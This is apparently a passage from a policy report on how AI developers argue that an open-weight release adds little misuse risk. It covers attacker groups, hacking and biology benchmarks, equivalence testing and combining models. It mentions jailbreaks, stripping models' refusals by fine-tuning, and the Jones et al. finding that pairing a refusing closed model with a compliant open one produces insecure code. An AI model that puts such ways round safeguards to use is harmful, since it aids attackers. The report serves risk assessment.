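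### Novices, criminal groups and states

Nobody has measured how many people in each group could use each kind of model. These entries are rough judgements and do not account for whether the model is good enough for the task.

| Candidate reference | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that runs on a personal computer | Yes, if there is a simple app | Yes | Yes |
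| Open-weight model that needs a server | Mostly through hosted versions | Yes, on rented or purchased hardware | Yes |
| Public service with strong safeguards | Easy to join, but harmful help is limited | Partly, through jailbreaks and replacement accounts | Partly, but the operator keeps records |
| Foreign service with weak safeguards | Often, unless language or payment gets in the way | Yes, and local police may struggle to get records | Yes, but a rival government may see the requests |
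| Vetted access | No | Rarely, through stolen or misused accounts | Possibly, through espionage or an approved organisation |
| Unreleased model | No | No | Only through theft, unless the state controls the developer |

The large open-weight model is a good reference for a criminal group but a poor one for a novice, at least until someone offers a hosted version with the refusals removed. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to rely on such ready-made tools. A developer that cites one reference model for all misusers will therefore be wrong about some of them.

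The 100 attackers in the Heron example might be 30 skilled criminals and 70 novices. All 30 criminals can run Cedar, but only 30 of the novices can. Heron, which is smaller and better known, raises the number of novices with a capable model to 60. As before, 60 attackers have a capable model without Heron and 90 have one with it, but the 30 it adds are all novices. If novices succeed 10% of the time with a capable model and 1% without one, Heron adds 30 × 0.09 = 2.7 successes rather than 4.8.

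Whether novices or experts matter more depends on the type of attack. Novices may matter most for fraud and sexual images, where many people can do harm with little skill. For an attack on a power grid, a few expert groups may account for nearly all the danger, and if they already run Cedar, Heron's wider reach adds little to that danger.

### When a second comparable release still adds risk

A second release adds risk when it gives a capable model to misusers who would not have found or used the first. This is most likely when the new developer is much better known, or when its licence attracts hosts and app makers that avoided the earlier model. The developer's nationality can have a similar effect. Companies that sell to the US government now have a reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of their products, so an equally capable American model might appear in more apps and services. Even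 if criminals don't care where a model comes from, they can benefit from those additional apps and services.

A new model that is easier to use adds risk when people knew about the cited model but could not make it work. Much lower hardware requirements or a simple app could bring in many new users, but a slightly lower price probably wouldn't. Skilled groups that already run the cited model would gain almost nothing.

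The persistence of open weights matters mainly when the reference model is closed. Fable 5 became unavailable overnight, whereas an open-weight model with the same capability would have kept working. If the reference model is itself downloadable and widely copied, releasing another open-weight model makes the capability only slightly more permanent.

A new release adds almost no risk when the likely misusers already run the cited model without its refusals and the new one is no easier to run. Developers seldom have direct evidence of what misusers already run, but they do know how they expect their own model to spread. A company that promotes its release as cheaper, simpler and available to people existing models have not reached should use the same forecast in its safety case.

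## Whether the cited model is really as capable

A misuser may be able to download and run the cited model but find it less capable than the new release at the task at hand. A developer that claims its release adds no risk therefore has to show, for each hazard domain, that the cited model is as capable as the release. Equal scores in general reasoning or coding are not enough, because each domain requires other skills. Troubleshooting a virology experiment takes practical laboratory knowledge, while breaking into a network takes a long series of actions in which one mistake can end the attempt. Developers also choose what to train their models on, so two models with the same general ability may differ a lot in either skill.

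*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST now calls for domain-specific evaluation. Tse and colleagues likewise define the models their framework covers by capability "in risk-relevant domains", not by overall ability.

### Level on general tests, apart on hacking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, runs the same tests on models from competing developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that open-weight model with several closed ones in July. In December 2025, CAISI had published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

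| Models compared | General tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond): 91.4 and 90.9. Maths (OTIS-AIME): 98.6 and 97.1 | ExploitBench: 21.4 and 38.1. CTF-Archive: 39.3 and 48.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro): 89.3 and 89.8. Maths (SMT): 93.1 and 91.8 | Cybench: 40.0 and 73.5. CVE-Bench: 50.5 and 65.6 |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking | Science questions (GPQA): 71.2 and 83.8 | Cybench: 49.5 and 40.0. CVE-Bench: 42.2 and 50.5 |

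If a developer in July 2026 had wanted to release an open-weight model with exactly Opus 4.8's scores, it could have cited GLM-5.2's science and maths results and called the two models equal. But its model would have scored almost 17 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit.

One reason for the mismatch is that the general tests have become too easy, so similar scores on them are weak evidence that two models are equally capable. All five models in CAISI's July comparison scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, but the four with ExploitBench scores ranged from 21% to 57% on that test.

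In the third row, gpt-oss was almost 13 points behind Kimi K2 Thinking in science but 9.5 points ahead on Cybench, a hacking test. A developer that picked its reference by general ability would have picked Kimi K2 Thinking, the weaker model on Cybench. That choice would have been right for CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where Kimi K2 Thinking led by 8 points.

General scores can also make an open model look less dangerous than it is. On CAISI's overall index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but on CAISI's hacking index it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the leading models in hacking than it was overall. A developer that judged it by the overall index would have underestimated the hacking capability attackers could already download, and so overestimated what its own release would add.

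Models that score about the same on general tests sometimes perform similarly in a specific domain too. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. It expected o4-mini to do better in biology because it had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's early training data. After training o4-mini to stop refusing, OpenAI found that it did no better. But OpenAI learned this only by running the biology tests, so the result doesn't justify skipping them.

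### Several skills within one domain

Even "hacking" is too broad a label for some comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported two kinds of test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's counterpart to CAISI. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. The other used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on a 32-step range called The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading hacking models even when it was new.

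AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it can't carry out a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. For marginal risk this distinction may matter little, since an attacker who relies on the model is stuck either way.

Two models that seem to perform about equally well on narrow tasks could differ greatly on a whole attack. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability 0.95 and cannot retry, it completes the attack with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 0.90 per step, the figure is about 3%, so the first model is almost six times as likely to succeed.

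The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by an outside company, Irregular, in which the Beam model succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Beam would therefore be the wrong reference for a model that could complete those scenarios, even if the two models had equal scores on the individual tasks.

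Partial credit can also hide a difference. ExploitBench gives a model points for each stage it reaches. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July release, scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the most dangerous stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. Another model could score 32% by reaching that stage a few times and failing early elsewhere, and it would be much more useful to an attacker.

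Relative capability in biology also depends on the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, December 2026) compared OpenAI's latest flagship with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about 61% on a virology troubleshooting test, roughly three points higher than the older one, and made a modest gain on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised biological knowledge. Neither model is open-weight, but the results show that whether an older model matches a newer one "in biology" can depend on which test is used.

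### Months behind the frontier

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models in months. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four months on narrow tasks and almost seven on AISI's cyber ranges. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, is six to seven months behind.

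These figures help defenders estimate how long they have to prepare, but they are a poor measure of parity because progress is uneven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. A model six months behind the frontier may be only slightly weaker when progress has been slow, but far weaker just after a jump like that.

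A lag stated in months can also obscure disagreement between evaluators. Epoch's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, puts the model level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. Yet Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits. Both may be right, since Epoch's index combines many tests and Anthropic was writing about one skill. But a developer releasing a Mythos-class model could cite Anthropic's description and report parity with GLM-5.3, while Epoch's index would suggest that the release adds some capability.

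Parity can arrive quickly as well. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so that result is weak evidence that they are equally capable on the hardest tasks. A test that both models fail can hide a difference between them just as easily as a test that both pass.

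### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A developer may support a claim that two models are equally capable by reporting no statistically significant difference between their scores. This result means only that the test did not detect a difference, perhaps because it was too small.

Suppose a new model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly and the reference answers 58% of another 200, with all the questions independent. The new model leads by 4 points. The standard error, which measures how much this lead would vary by chance, is:

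√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly −6 to +14 points. The lead is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a lead of 10 points. A true lead of 8 points fits the result about as well as no lead.

To show equivalence, the developer has to first fix a margin, the largest lead it would consider harmless, and then show that the interval stays within it. For a marginal-risk claim, only the interval's upper limit matters, because the claim still holds if the new model is worse. With a margin of 5 points, the model in the example fails, since its lead could be as large as 14.

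To pass, two models that both scored exactly 60% would each have to answer about 740 questions, enough to shrink the interval to 5 points either side. If the models really are equal, each would need about 1,500 questions for a four-in-five chance of passing. With an observed lead of 4 points, as in the example, passing would take about 18,400 questions each, because the interval would have to shrink to 1 point either side.

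Real tests of dangerous skills are much smaller. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, and AISI used 70 narrow ones. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Even the near-tie between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond is less certain than it looks. CAISI's standard error is 2 points for each model, so if the errors are independent, the 95% interval for GLM-5.2's lead is about −5 to +6 points.

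Giving both models the same questions narrows the interval, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose both models in the example answer the same 200 questions. Both get 100 right, only the new model gets another 24, only the reference gets another 16, and both miss the remaining 60. The scores remain 62% and 58%, but the interval for the difference narrows to about −2 to +10 points, which is still too wide for a 5-point margin.

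The developer has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, after finding an upper limit of 14 points, it could decide that 15 is harmless. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, similarly calls for evaluators in uplift studies to specify the rule they will use to judge whether an observed effect is material. The EU Code doesn't give a number for its "negligible margin of error", so a developer that relies on it would have to supply one.

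A reasonable margin also depends on what the test measures. A five-point margin may be harmless on a quiz about well-known facts, but it is probably too generous on a test of single steps in a long attack, because small differences at each step multiply over the whole attack.

### What equal treatment requires

A model's test score depends partly on the tools, instructions and time that testers give it. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its maths tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment of 23 July. A developer that takes the reference model's score from one report and its own model's score from another can accidentally create or erase a small lead.

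To compare capability fairly, testers have to give both models the same tools and comparable effort, remove refusals from both, and fine-tune both equally hard. Departures from this push the result in different directions:

| Unequal treatment | Effect on the capability the release appears to add |
|---|---|
| Only the new model gets web browsing, extra attempts or fine-tuning | Too high |
| Only the reference gets them | Too low |
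| Testers remove refusals from the reference but not from the new model | Too low |
| Testers remove refusals from the new model but leave a closed reference behind its filters | Too high, although the result may describe the help that the public can get |
| Neither model gets fine-tuning | Either way, depending on which model would improve more |

Errors that overstate a release's marginal risk are safer than errors that understate it, because a release that passes anyway has passed a harder test. OpenAI made an error of the safer kind when it fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models it was compared with. Developers have an incentive to understate the risk, and outsiders may find that error hard to notice.

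*CyberDualEval* (2026) shows how much providers' filters can distort a comparison. Three open-weight models led the seven closed ones in harmful hacking work when each had two attempts, and five of the closed models completed none of the risky phases. Those five may not have lacked the skill, because filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models. Someone who read these results as a ranking of ability would badly underestimate the closed models.

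CAISI handled the problem by testing the leading closed models with their outer filters off. It also ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so that no hosting company's filters could interfere. But it left every model's trained refusals in place, so its figures are not worst-case results. Those refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because the model refused none of the ten exploit tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards.

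SecureBio instead left refused questions out of the score on its knowledge tests. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 questions and gets 60 of the rest right. Its score is 60% if the refused questions don't count and 30% if they count as failures. Neither score shows how it would have done on the 100 it refused, which may well be the most dangerous ones. The only way to find out is to stop the model from refusing.

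The same model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). In early November, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A developer comparing its release with a hosted model should therefore test both at about the same time and record the dates.

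Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek, yet within two months it was claiming hacking scores competitive with those of leading US systems. The gain presumably came from further training. GLM-5.2's published scores therefore understated what a well-resourced group could have achieved with the same base model, although few criminals have Z.ai's staff or computers.

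For the same reason, skipping fine-tuning for both models can bias the comparison. Suppose two models each score 60% as released. With the same further training, the new one rises to 80% and the reference to 65%. The models look equal without fine-tuning, but an attacker who can fine-tune would gain 15 points from the release. A developer that cannot fine-tune every candidate could remove refusals from all of them and fully fine-tune only its own model and the strongest one or two references.

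Giving models "the same effort" can mean giving them the same number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, or the same amount of money. AISI gave every model up to 100 million tokens per range run. At advertised prices, that cost about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, unless its failures alert the defenders first.

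More attempts do not always raise a model's scores. They did not when OpenAI had gpt-oss answer some biology questions many times and took the most common answer. A developer can check whether extra attempts matter by increasing them for both its own model and the reference model until the scores stop rising.

Evaluators differ on whether to test every model with the same settings. SecureBio does so for its public dashboard, which covers biology scores for models from nine companies. CAISI used developer-recommended settings for GLM-5.2. Identical settings are easier to check, but a setup that a developer designed around its own model may handicap a rival's. Since people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever settings work, a marginal-risk comparison should probably use the best known setup for each model and publish both setups. At present, outsiders often cannot check the setups.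 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes many assessments as opaque, which may keep dangerous information from spreading but makes it hard to compare findings from different evaluators.

### Citing a different model for each test

A developer may find that no single existing model matches its own on every test, but that on each test at least one does. This supports a claim of no added risk only if misusers can combine the existing models.

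Suppose Heron's developer is considering a different attack, one that takes three steps. Heron completes each step 90% of the time. Three open-weight rivals, Elm, Fir and Hazel, are each that good at one step but manage the other two only 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the three:

| Model used | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
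|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Elm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Fir | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Hazel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8% |
| All three, each on its best step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

The developer can cite Elm for the first step, Fir for the second and Hazel for the third, and report that Heron leads on none of them. Heron adds no successes for attackers who can combine the three rivals perfectly, but for attackers who use one model at a time, it is nine times as effective as any of the three and adds about 65 successes per 100 attempts.

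Most cases will fall between the best single rival and a perfect combination of models. If each of the two handovers between models fails one time in five, the combination succeeds 0.73 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 47%, of the time, and Heron adds 26 successes per 100 attempts. If only half the attackers can combine models that well, Heron adds about 46. The developer could report both extremes and give evidence about where real misusers fall. It could do neither if it tested each model only on separate steps. Under the EU Code's single-reference rule, only the comparison with one rival would count.

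Combining models can also make a modest release more dangerous than it looks. Suppose only Elm and Fir exist and attackers can pair them perfectly. The pair completes the attack 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%, of the time. Hazel's developer could correctly report that Hazel alone succeeds 8% of the time, the same as Elm alone. But once Hazel is released, attackers can use it for the third step and succeed 73% of the time, which is about 49 more successes per 100 attempts.

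In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found early evidence that combining models can matter. They paired capable closed models that refused harmful requests with weaker open-weight models that mostly complied. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 examples, while neither managed more than about 3% alone.

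The gain depended on which models were paired. Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate of Mistral 7B, another open model, from 24% to 50%, but raised Llama 2 13B's only from 0% to 4%. Mixtral 8x7B gained nothing from Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the test questions were synthetic and that GPT-4, rather than security experts, graded the answers. But only a very large grading error could explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

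Later work with stronger models found the same unevenness. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that pairing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5 did not improve Qwen's score on a set of biology questions, while pairing Llama 3.1 405B with Gemini 2.5 raised Llama's score by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's own score was low partly because it refused questions, so some of that gain would disappear if the misuser removed its refusals. On a test of hacking real software, *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gain for one small open-weight model and none for another of about the same size.

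These studies mostly combine a capable model with one that complies with harmful requests, whereas Elm, Fir and Hazel all comply and differ only in skill. The studies show that a combination of models can outperform each model alone, but not how well several downloadable models would divide the work of a long attack. A developer that cites a different rival model for each test would have to run those rivals together on the whole task and compare the result with its own model's.
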